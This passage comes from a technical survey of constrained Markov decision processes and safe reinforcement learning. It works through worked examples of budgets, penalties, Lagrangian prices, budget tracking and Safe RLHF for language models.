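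Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, address the computation needed to solve the program again whenever the starting distribution changes. They use its dual, a companion program whose solution gives a number for each starting state and a multiplier for each budget. Averaging the old state numbers over a new starting distribution, with a correction for the budget, gives an upper bound on the best reward from that distribution.

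For the two-state problem at β = 0.8, these numbers are 0 for the left and 2 for the right, and the correction is zero because the budget is zero. The bound for any other start is therefore 2(1 − β). This bound is exact when β is at least 0.5, but at β = 0.3 it gives 1.4, while the true optimum is 1. It was the tightest of three upper bounds in Tercan and Ozay's numerical comparison. An engineer can use it to check how much reward an existing policy could be losing before deciding whether to solve the problem again.

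### Finding the best deterministic policy is hard

Some engineers would accept a lower reward to avoid randomising. Szepesvári gives the examples of websites and autonomous cars, where random decisions are hard to explain and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, as Feinberg (2000) proved in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*.

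The proof uses a classic problem about directed graphs, which is to decide whether some route visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Such a route is a Hamiltonian cycle. Szepesvári's version of the proof turns the graph into a decision problem:

1. Make each vertex a state and each outgoing edge an action that leads to the next vertex.
2. Choose a starting vertex and give a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves it. Give no other rewards.
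3. Set γ = 1/2 and require the expected discounted total to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), where N is the number of vertices. Two limits, one from above and one from below, express this requirement.

A deterministic policy that returns to the start every m steps has a total of 1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − γ^m), and one that never returns has a total of 1. With four vertices, the required total is 16/15. A cycle of three gives 8/7 and a cycle of two gives 4/3, so only a cycle through all four vertices meets the limits. An efficient way to find a deterministic policy within the limits would therefore also find Hamiltonian cycles efficiently.

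A randomised policy can meet the same limits without a Hamiltonian cycle. For example, suppose one deterministic policy returns every three steps and another never returns. Using the first with probability 7/15 gives an average of 1 + (7/15) · (1/7) = 16/15. The linear program can find such a solution quickly, but the solution does not show whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives a second hardness proof, based on the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The agent takes or skips each item in turn, and taking an item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost. The paper states the result for limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, but it also applies to budgets on expected total cost, because a deterministic policy in this problem has the same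 total cost on every run.

Suppose the weight limit is 4 and the items have values of 8, 4 and 3 and weights of 3, 2 and 2. The best choice without randomising is the first item alone, worth 8. An agent with a budget on expected weight can always take the first item and take the second item with probability 1/2, for an expected value of 10. It randomises over only one item, which is consistent with the theorem for a single budget. The agent can find this solution easily by taking items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until the budget runs out.

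Both proofs concern exact solutions. For many kinds of limit, polynomial-time algorithms can find deterministic policies that are close to the best.

### Haviv's example

Even when only one policy meets the limit, that policy can look wrong partway through a run. Haviv's 1996 paper, *On constrained Markov decision processes*, gives an example. From the starting state x, the process enters chain 1 or reaches state y, each with probability 0.5. A chain here is a group of states that the process never leaves. At y, the agent makes the only decision in the problem:

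| Where the process ends up | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| Chain 1, by chance | $0 | 0.2 |
| Chain 2, if the agent takes action a at y | $10 | At most 0.05 |
| Chain 3, if the agent takes action b at y | $20 | 0.1 |

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. If the run starts at x, action b would make this share 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the agent has to take action a. But if the run started at y, action b would meet the same limit, with a share of 0.1, and earn twice as much as action a. The optimal policy from x is therefore not optimal from y, which violates Bellman's principle.

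Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that a form of the principle still holds if the limit at y accounts for the rest of the problem. Chain 1 contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the expected share, which leaves 0.025 for the runs that reach y. Half of all runs reach y, so the residual limit there is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Action a is the best choice at y that meets this limit. Chong and colleagues prove more generally that an optimal policy remains optimal at every state it can reach, provided that each state has its own residual limit.

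Applying the original limit afresh at each state can also be too lax. In an example from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), the agent must collect at least half a unit of some benefit on average. It reaches state A or state B with equal probability, and B provides no benefit. At A, it can collect either one unit and no reward, or half a unit and a reward of 1. Half a unit meets the limit at A, so an agent that applied the limit only there would choose the reward. Its average over both states would then be a quarter of a unit, half the required amount.

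### Squander or save

Chong and colleagues doubt that their residual limit would satisfy Haviv. An agent at y knows that it will never enter chain 1, but chain 1 is the only reason it can't take action b. Their "squander or save" example shows the opposite problem, a residual limit that is far too loose. A person wins or loses a lottery and then decides how to spend money. The expected share of time spent bankrupt must not exceed 0.3. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give these figures, with a 10 percent chance of winning:

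| Outcome and decision | Enjoyment | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win and squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win and save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose and squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose and save | 10 | 0.2 |

Squandering after a loss breaks the limit even if the person saves after a win. Squandering only after a win has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit of 0.3, and it raises expected enjoyment from 12 to 14. Under the best deterministic policy, a lottery winner is therefore certain to go bankrupt. The residual limit after a win is (0.3 − 0.18)/0.1 = 1.2, which has no effect because the expected cost after a win can't exceed 1. This limit becomes even looser as winning becomes less likely.

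With these figures, though, the result depends on ruling out randomised policies. Squandering adds 50 units of enjoyment per unit of bankruptcy after a loss, but only about 21 after a win. The best randomised policy therefore saves after a win and has a 0.64 probability of squandering after a loss, for an expected enjoyment of 17.75. Now the losers exceed the limit, with an average of 0.33, and the winners stay far enough below it to compensate. If squandering a win were worth 100 instead of 50, the best randomised policy would also bankrupt the winners. Randomising changes which group bears the risk, but a budget on expected cost still allows one group to far exceed the limit.

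### Is the limit itself badly posed?

Haviv blamed the form of the limit and preferred sample-path constraints, which require the long-run share of bad states to stay within the limit with probability one. A lottery winner could then no longer squander the money. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, Ross and Varadarajan (1991) proved that if any policy meets such a limit, some policy that depends only on the current state meets it and comes as close as desired to the best reward. But no policy meets it in Haviv's example, because half of all runs enter chain 1, where the share is 0.2. Haviv acknowledged this difficulty but did not resolve it.

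Chong and colleagues argue that limits should apply only to the consequences of decisions. The agent can't prevent the process from entering chain 1, so they would set separate limits for chains 2 and 3 and none for chain 1. Action b is then allowed at y and is the best choice from both x and y. In the lottery example, a separate limit for each of the four outcomes makes the person save whether they win or lose.

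This changes what the limit protects. With action b, the overall share of bad states from x is 0.15, above the original 0.125. An expected budget suits costs that can sensibly offset one another across runs, such as a factory's permitted emissions averaged over many runs. In that case, the emissions in chain 1 count even if no one could have prevented them, and the stricter limit of 0.05 at y is correct. If bad states are injuries to people near a robot, a separate limit makes more sense, because low risk on other runs does not protect the people near it now.

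Another option is to keep the expected budget but add the remaining limit to the state. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) shows that this makes the agent's later decisions consistent with its original plan.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal) changes the constraint instead. After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from that point on must stay below a threshold θ(s) for the current state. Low costs early in a run then can't offset high costs later, and safe runs can't offset dangerous ones.

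Under this stricter limit, the agent may need to remember how it reached a state. Suppose a run starts in s1 or s2 with equal probability and then passes through s3, where the agent can take a zero-cost action or one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 at s1 and 1 at s2 and s3. An agent that doesn't remember the starting state must always take the zero-cost action at s3, because the run may have started in s1. Remembering it lets the agent take the other action whenever the run started in s2, for an expected reward of γ/2.

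Gan and Mandal prove that finding a memoryless policy that is even approximately optimal is NP-hard here. Policies with memory are easier to compute. Their algorithm, value-set iteration, stores a set of possible pairs of future reward and future cost for each state. It starts with sets that are too large and repeatedly removes pairs whose cost exceeds the threshold or that no choice of actions can produce from the pairs left in the next states. The backward pruning that finds viable states is similar, but removes whole states instead of pairs.

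Rounding the pairs to a grid makes the procedure stop after finitely many rounds. For a fixed discount factor, it runs in polynomial time and finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose expected cost never exceeds a threshold by more than δ. While acting, the agent keeps one target pair of reward and cost, which it updates after each step, instead of storing its whole history.

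## Can a price on violations do the job of a safe action set?

When no list of safe actions is correct, an engineer can instead subtract a price λ from the reward for each unit of cost, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc. In a deterministic problem, a large enough fixed price can enforce a limit of zero violations. A budget above zero usually requires adjusting the price during learning, and even the correct price may not determine which policy the agent should follow.

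### What a fixed penalty can enforce

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent can then collect at most 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A penalty of 101 therefore deters any action that is certain to cause a violation immediately, because no amount of reward could make up for it. But an action with a 1 percent chance of a violation has an expected penalty of only 1.01. The agent will take that risk for any gain above 1.01, which is only slightly more than the largest reward from a single step. A penalty of 10,100 would rule out this risk, but the agent would then accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a violation for the same gain.

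Deterministic problems have no such small risks. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is then enough, provided that failure ends the run and that every state that is not viable leads to failure within T steps. Above a certain threshold, every policy that is optimal with the penalty stays among the viable states and earns as much as the best safe policy. Larger penalties have the same effect. A sufficient threshold is

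p∗ = [ R · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here R is the highest reward per step in non-viable states. R_in is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a viable state, and R_out is the highest reward for any other action. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value in any viable state. The first term is the most reward that an agent in a non-viable state can collect before it fails. Dividing by γ^T compensates for the discounting of a penalty that arrives T steps late.

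With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and worst-case values of the other terms, the threshold is about 2 if failure is immediate. It rises to 177 if failure can take 100 steps and to about 15,000 if it can take 500. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest sign of unavoidable failure rather than the failure itself.

A small penalty is enough to make the car brake. From distance 5 and speed 2, accelerating had a value of 4.8 and stopping safely had a value of 4.61. A penalty p on the crash two steps later reduces the value of accelerating to 4.8 − 0.81p, so any p above 0.235 makes the car brake in time from that state.

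The required penalty also depends on how the engineer writes the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the required penalty was 111, because the satellite could collect that reward while already moving too fast to avoid failure. When the reward subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the required penalty was 136, because those deductions lowered the value of safe states.

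These results require a limit of zero. Massiani and colleagues show that if the limit allows some risk, there may be no penalty that makes every optimal policy acceptable.

### A price that follows the cost

Suppose the building's manager now lets the parcel robot pass two people per trip on average. The robot earns a reward of 10 and passes four people if it takes the lobby, and earns 6 and passes one person if it takes the corridor. The best policy uses the lobby on one trip in three, for an average reward of 7.33 and an average of exactly two people passed per trip.

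The Lagrangian combines reward and budget in one expression:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ · (V_c(π) − B)

V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and B is the budget. The price λ, which is never negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (V_c(π) − B))

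where η is a step size. The price rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below it.

Let η = 0.1 and let the price start at 0. The robot takes the lobby, passes two more people than the limit allows, and the price rises by 0.2. After seven such trips the price is 1.4. The lobby is now worth 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 and the corridor 6 − 1.4 = 4.6, so the robot takes the corridor and the price falls to 1.3. From then on the robot repeats one lobby trip and two corridor trips. Its average reward and cost over each cycle equal those of the best policy.

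The first seven trips still put the robot 14 people over budget, and the cycle never offsets this excess. With η = 0.01, the robot would take 67 lobby trips before its first corridor trip and would be 134 people over budget. A larger step shortens this initial phase but makes the price swing more widely.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) reports that baselines also exceeded the budget early in tests with a quadrotor and a building. It measures regret, the reward lost relative to the best policy that stays within the budget. The baselines, whose price on violations started at zero, had less regret at first because they exceeded the budget. By the last episode of one test, the primal-dual baseline had a regret of 94, compared with 57 for a method that looks for the right balance from the first episode.

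### Triple-Q

Q-learning can use a price on violations if it learns two tables, one estimating future reward and the other, called a constraint critic, estimating future constraint cost. The agent takes the action that maximizes the reward estimate minus the price λ times the cost estimate.

Both tables must describe the same future behaviour. If each used its own best action at the junction, the reward table would use the lobby's value of 10 and the cost table would use the corridor's cost of 1, but no route offers both. The learner therefore updates both tables with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, instead of a maximum. This rule is called SARSA.

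Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used this design in Triple-Q. The name refers to two Q-functions and a "virtual queue", Z, which records how far the agent has fallen short of its limit. The limit takes the form of a utility that must reach at least ρ per episode on average. A cost between 0 and 1 becomes a utility when the engineer subtracts it from 1. For a planned total of K episodes, the algorithm works as follows:

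1. Divide the episodes into frames of K^0.6 episodes each.
2. At each step, take the action with the highest value of Q + (Z / K^0.2) · C, where Q estimates future reward and C future utility.
3. Move both entries for the previous state and action towards the reward or utility received, plus the estimate for the action taken next, plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent visits the pair more often.
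4. At the end of a frame, replace Z with max(0, Z + ρ + ε − U), where U is the average estimated utility per episode in that frame and ε is a small safety margin. Reset the visit counts and start the next frame.

With 100,000 episodes, there are 100 frames of 1,000 episodes each, and the price is Z/10. The price stays constant within a frame to give the tables time to adapt to it. Resetting the counts raises the learning rate again so that the tables can adapt to the next price.

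Wei and colleagues proved that regret over K episodes grows no faster than K^(4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per episode therefore shrinks like K^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many episodes. They also proved that the total violation is zero once K is large enough, if some policy exceeds the required utility by a margin δ. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the transitions or a simulator.

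The theorem's formula for "large enough" requires more than 10^40 episodes, even with two states, two actions, two steps per episode and δ = 0.5. Such worst-case constants are usually very pessimistic, but the proof still gives no assurance for any training run of realistic length.

Total violation can also be zero even if the agent exceeded the limit in earlier episodes, because the margin ε makes it slightly more careful than necessary in later ones, which offsets the excess. The robot could offset its 14 extra people by aiming for 1.9 people per trip over the next 140 trips.

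### Several policies tie at the correct price

The robot's correct price is 4/3. At this price, the lobby is worth 10 − 16/3 ≈ 4.67 and the corridor 6 − 4/3 ≈ 4.67, so both routes and every mixture of them are equally good, and the agent would gain nothing by using the lobby exactly one time in three. A greedy agent picks the route with the higher estimated value and uses it every time.

This happens whenever the best policy has to randomise, as in the two-state example with a budget of zero. For any fixed price, some deterministic policy is optimal, so a randomised policy can at best tie with it.

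*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which all policies tie. An agent patrols three regions. From region 0 it must move to region 1 or region 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2, and as much as possible in region 0. The best policy is to toss a coin at every step, which gives each region a third of the time.

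Since the agent must visit regions 1 and 2 often enough, the prices λ₁ and λ₂ act as bonuses for being there. Apart from a constant, the reward is 1 in region 0, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2. The table shows what the agent does at different prices.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Best behaviour | Time in region 0 | Time in region 1 | Time in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Alternate between regions 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
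| 1.2 | 1.1 | Stay in region 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.2 | Stay in region 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Anything | Any | Any | Any |

At the correct prices, 1 and 1, the agent earns 1 per step wherever it goes. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the coin-tossing one, and finding the right one is as hard as the original problem. A greedy agent with a fixed table fails whatever the prices are, because it always leaves region 0 in the same direction and never visits the third region again.

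### Updating the price while acting

The robot's cycle suggests a solution. None of its individual trips followed the best policy, but the changing price made it switch routes at the right frequency. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep the price changing after training has finished:

1. During training, add the multipliers to the state and sample them across their whole range. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method can then learn the best action for each combination of state and prices.
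2. While acting, start all multipliers at zero and follow the learned policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Raise the multiplier of every requirement that fell short in that period, lower the others, and return to step 2.

The robot would learn to take the lobby when the price is below 4/3 and the corridor otherwise. The price serves as memory because it rises with every person over budget and falls with every person under it. In that way it is like a record of the remaining budget, which an engineer can also add to the state.

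Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the long-run averages in a single run meet every requirement with probability one, if some policy can exceed all the requirements and each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's performance. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the average over many runs. With one requirement, the average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best, where B here bounds how far a single measurement can be from its limit. For the robot, B = 2 and η = 0.1 allow a loss of 0.2 per trip, but its cycle loses nothing.

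In the patrol problem, the agent alternated between never staying in region 1 and always staying there, and spent one third of its time there on average. A standard primal-dual method also switched, but it had to relearn its behaviour each time. In one case its policy changed about 8,000 rounds after the price crossed 1, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four areas of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

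The guarantee does not cover shorter periods. The agent also has to keep measuring its costs after deployment, and its behaviour changes with the price. An operator who wants to test one policy, approve it and leave it unchanged needs a different solution.

### Settling on a single policy

One option is to save every policy from training and pick one at random for each run. Average performance is then close to the best, but the operator must store thousands of tables or networks, and any one of them may be far from optimal. Zhou, Wei and Ying (2024) point out in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* that Triple-Q has this weakness. Their successor, PRI, relies on the fact that an optimal policy needs little randomisation when there are few budgets. It runs Triple-Q repeatedly to discard unnecessary actions, learns how often to use each remaining deterministic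 policy, and then combines them into one randomised policy. For "well-separated" problems, where the necessary actions are easier to tell from the others, PRI lowers the growth of regret from K^(4/5) to √K, with zero total violation.

Another option is to break the tie by adding a small bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of the policy. For the robot, a bonus of weight τ changes the best policy at price λ to

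probability of the lobby = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 3λ) / τ))

The expression 4 − 3λ is the lobby's advantage over the corridor at price λ. The probability now changes smoothly with the price, so each price has exactly one best policy. Such methods usually also pull the price slightly towards zero at every update, which damps its swings. With τ = 0.1 for both terms, the price settles at about 1.35, and the robot uses the lobby on 38 percent of trips.

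But this policy passes 2.135 people per trip, slightly more than the manager allows, because the price stops changing only when the excess balances the pull towards zero. Lowering the limit by about 0.14 would correct this.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines all three ingredients in an algorithm called FlexDOME. The algorithm starts with a large safety margin and strong regularisation (the entropy bonus and the pull on the price), and reduces both as the agent learns. The paper measures violations so that a careful episode cannot offset a dangerous one. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) justifies this measure with the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for past crashes by being overly safe later.

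The robot's cycle performs badly on this measure. With cancelling, it is never more than 15 people over budget in total during 3,000 trips. But about 1,000 of those trips go through the lobby, and each is two people over budget, so the total without cancelling is about 2,000. That total grows in proportion to the number of trips. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) found that regret without cancelling can also grow this way in simulations of the standard method, while its regularised version avoided the problem.

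The table compares three algorithms on this stricter measure. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures for a million episodes only show how different the growth rates are.

| Method | Growth of regret | Regret term at one million episodes | Growth of violation | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues | √T | 1,000 | √T | No |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | T^0.93 | 380,000 | T^0.93 | Yes |
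| Zuo and colleagues | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | Nearly constant | Yes |

FlexDOME therefore loses more reward than the method of Stradi and colleagues, but it has almost no further violations and produces a usable final policy. All three results are for problems small enough to fit in a table, and FlexDOME also estimates the transition probabilities.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees for the final policy to large state spaces without learning a transition model. The guarantees require that a suitable class of functions, such as weighted sums of known features, can represent the values. When the values are stored in a table, the paper also improves an earlier bound on the number of episodes from ε^(−14) to ε^(−6), where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error then multiplies the bound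 by 64 instead of 16,384.

Learning a model can make the problem much easier. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that if the final policy may exceed the budget by ε, its model-based algorithm needs no more episodes than an unconstrained problem, up to logarithmic factors. Requiring zero violation multiplies the bound by H²/ζ², where H is the length of an episode and ζ is how far below the budget the most careful policy can stay. This is a factor of 400 for ten-step episodes with ζ = 0.5. The algorithm still uses prices, and in each episode it mixes the policies from several price updates.

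### Prices in language-model training

A language model can produce far too many responses for anyone to list the safe ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to give responses people prefer. People may prefer a response because it is helpful or because it is harmless, and a single preference score hides the conflict between the two. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately and sets a price on harm.

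Human annotators ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, whose output is above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Separating the two questions also made annotators agree more often. They agreed on 69 percent of helpfulness judgements and 67 percent of safety judgements, compared with 62 percent for a combined ranking.

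Dai and colleagues first require the cost of every response to satisfy C ≤ 0, which would amount to a safe action set. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they limit the average cost instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where d is an adjustable margin. With d = 0, nine harmless responses with a cost of −1 could offset one harmful response with a cost of 5. The training program raises the multiplier when a moving average of the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

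They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. The share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent on their test prompts, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The price on violations was only one cause of this improvement, because each round also used new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

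In a more direct test of the moving price, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than the moving price, according to GPT-4's judgements. But seven widely spaced weights could easily miss a good one. Safe RLHF also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, which breaks ties much as the entropy bonus does. In principle, then, some fixed weight would lead to the same final model, and the moving price is mainly a way to find that weight.

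*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that handle images as well as text. It divides the combined objective by 1 + λ to keep the training steps from becoming too large when the multiplier λ is high. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

Other successors change the limit or when the price applies. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two that address the weakness of limits on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a statistical guarantee of safety at a chosen confidence level. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so many harmless responses can no longer offset a few very harmful ones. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off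 between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

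## Can a budget for the whole run be turned into a limit on each action?

A budget for the whole run can be turned into a limit on each action if the agent knows more than its location. One way is to add the remaining budget to the state and treat an action as safe if it stays within that budget. This keeps every run within the budget, which is stricter than limiting the average. Another way is to give each state an allowance, called a Lyapunov function, and limit the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves. This controls only the average, and whether it leads to the best policy depends on the starting policy.

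### The remaining budget as part of the state

Suppose the parcel robot makes two deliveries in a morning and may pass at most two people in total. At this hour, it passes two people if it goes through the lobby and none if it takes the corridor. It earns 10 for delivering the first parcel through the lobby and 6 through the corridor. The second parcel is urgent, so it earns 20 through the lobby and 8 through the corridor. With only two trips, we don't need discounting.

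No fixed list of safe actions is right for the second trip. The lobby is acceptable if the robot took the corridor first, and breaks the limit if it did not. Let b be the number of people the robot may still pass. Each trip lowers b by the number of people passed, and the safe action set becomes

S(s, b) = { a : every possible cost of a in s is at most b }

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the same test but records the cost so far instead of the budget left. The table works backwards from the second trip.

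| Trip | Budget left | Value of lobby | Value of corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | 20 | 8 | Lobby |
| Second | 0 | Not allowed | 8 | Corridor |
| First | 2 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 6 + 20 = 26 | Corridor |

The robot saves its budget for the urgent parcel because the restricted maximum at budget 0 is 8. If it were trained with the ordinary maximum and its actions were filtered only at run time, its estimated return from taking the lobby first would be 30, but it would earn 18.

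The test depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so the contraction proof for single-step constraints still applies, again assuming that every reachable state has a safe action. If the robot always passed one person in the corridor, taking the lobby first would leave it with a budget of 0 and no safe action on the second trip. Backward pruning would remove that combination of place and budget because it is not viable. These dead ends cannot occur if every state has an action that uses none of the budget.

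### A limit on every run

The stricter limit can reduce reward. When the robot passed four people in the lobby and the limit of two was an average over trips, the best policy earned 7.33 per trip. If the robot may not pass more than two people on any trip, it can never use the lobby and earns 6.

In return, the agent no longer has to randomise. If a randomised policy stays within the budget on every run, every action it might choose must be safe. Always taking the best of those actions is therefore safe and earns at least as much.

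The agent does have to remember how much of its budget it has used. Suppose a robot that takes the corridor on its first trip passes two people on half of all mornings and nobody on the others. A robot that tracks its budget takes the lobby on the second trip whenever its remaining budget allows, and earns an average of 14 on that trip. One that doesn't must always take the corridor on the second trip, and earns only 8. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that the loss from not tracking the budget can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

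### The price is a larger table

With a budget of two people, b can be 0, 1 or 2, so the table has three times as many rows. Each additional budget multiplies the number of rows again. Fractional costs add even more rows, because almost every sequence of actions can lead to a different total. Fifteen choices between an action with a cost and one without can produce 2^15, or 32,768, different totals.

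Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. When the budget applies to every run, randomising no longer makes the knapsack problem easy, and finding the best policy is NP-hard. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

Rounding each cost down to a multiple of ℓ makes the table smaller, but the recorded total after H steps can be up to Hℓ too low. The resulting policy collects at least as much reward as the best policy for the true budget but may exceed that budget by up to Hℓ. In tests with one state and random costs, exact planning over 15 steps took about a minute. With rounding, and with permission to exceed the budget by up to 10 percent, planning over 100 steps took about two seconds.

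If the budget must never be exceeded, an engineer can lower it in advance by the largest possible rounding error, but the reward may then fall sharply. With a budget of 1.99 instead of 2, the robot could never use the lobby, and its reward would fall from 26 to 14.

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) avoids this by storing the reward the agent still has to earn instead of its remaining budget. The planner then looks for the lowest-cost way to earn that reward. With a target of 26, for example, the robot can earn 6 by taking the corridor, which leaves a target of 20 for the second trip. Only the lobby meets that target, and the total cost is 2, which is within the budget. Rounding now affects only the reward, so the policy can stay within its budget without any overshoot.

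When transitions are random, the planner chooses a separate target for each possible next state. The immediate reward plus the probability-weighted average of these targets must be at least the current target. This is why the method also works for a budget on expected cost, where the cost allowed on one run depends on what the agent would do on others.

McMahan proves that the method finds near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time for a budget on the expected total, the total on every run, or the running total at every moment. Whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years. The method needs the transition probabilities and handles one such budget at a time.

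### Budget tracking with neural networks

Removing unaffordable actions requires knowing what each action can cost. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, dropped this requirement by changing the reward instead. Their agent sees its remaining budget z, which starts at d and changes by

z′ = (z − c(s, a)) / γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The division reflects the fact that later costs count for less. With γ_c = 0.9 and a budget of 2, spending 1 now leaves enough for a cost of 1.11 at the next step. In their experiments they set γ_c to 1, so that z is simply the amount left.

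In the ideal version, the agent receives an infinite penalty once z falls below zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that any optimal policy with a finite total penalty is then the best policy that stays within its budget with probability one. A program must use a finite penalty n, which only approximates this problem. However large n is, the agent may still accept a small enough risk of exceeding its budget.

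The change affects only the environment, so an engineer can combine it with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues tried it with three standard deep-learning methods on a simulated pendulum. They trained each method five times and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs. Every run stayed within the budget, while versions with a Lagrange multiplier sometimes exceeded it. This is good evidence that the failure rate is low, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. A method that fails on average once in 500 runs would still have about a 37 percent chance of showing no failures in 500 runs.

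On a double pendulum, the agents with a limit on average cost met it by keeping costs low from some starting positions and incurring high costs from others. Tracking the remaining budget prevented this. When the researchers kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget, the agent became too cautious and left much of its budget unused. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could follow budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining.

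Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again, probably because such large penalties made training less stable. In a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the limit even after training. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends budget tracking to text generation. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, so each token is an action and each response is a run. The method guides the choice of tokens with small critics that work on the language model's internal representations, and it needs no Lagrange multiplier. Its guarantee covers every response, whereas Safe RLHF limits only the average cost across responses. But the method can only limit harm that the cost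 function detects, so a dangerous answer with a low cost score would still pass.

### A bounded penalty for systems that never stop

A power plant or a wireless transmitter may run for years without a reset, and its operator may care about long-run averages. A single overspend is then not a disaster, and an infinite penalty would be out of proportion. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add the accumulated violation z to the state but give it a bounded penalty. The value of z rises when a step exceeds the limit and falls when a step stays below it. The learner's reward for a step is

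r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

The function Φ is zero when z is negative. It equals Λz²/(2W) from z = 0 to z = W, then continues as a straight line with slope Λ. The penalty for one more unit of violation therefore rises gradually from 0 to Λ and stays there. Suppose the agent runs for 10,000 steps and some policy can satisfy the limit with 0.5 to spare per step. The method then sets W = 100 and Λ = 4, so one more unit of violation adds a penalty of about 1 when z is 25 and 4 when z is above 100.

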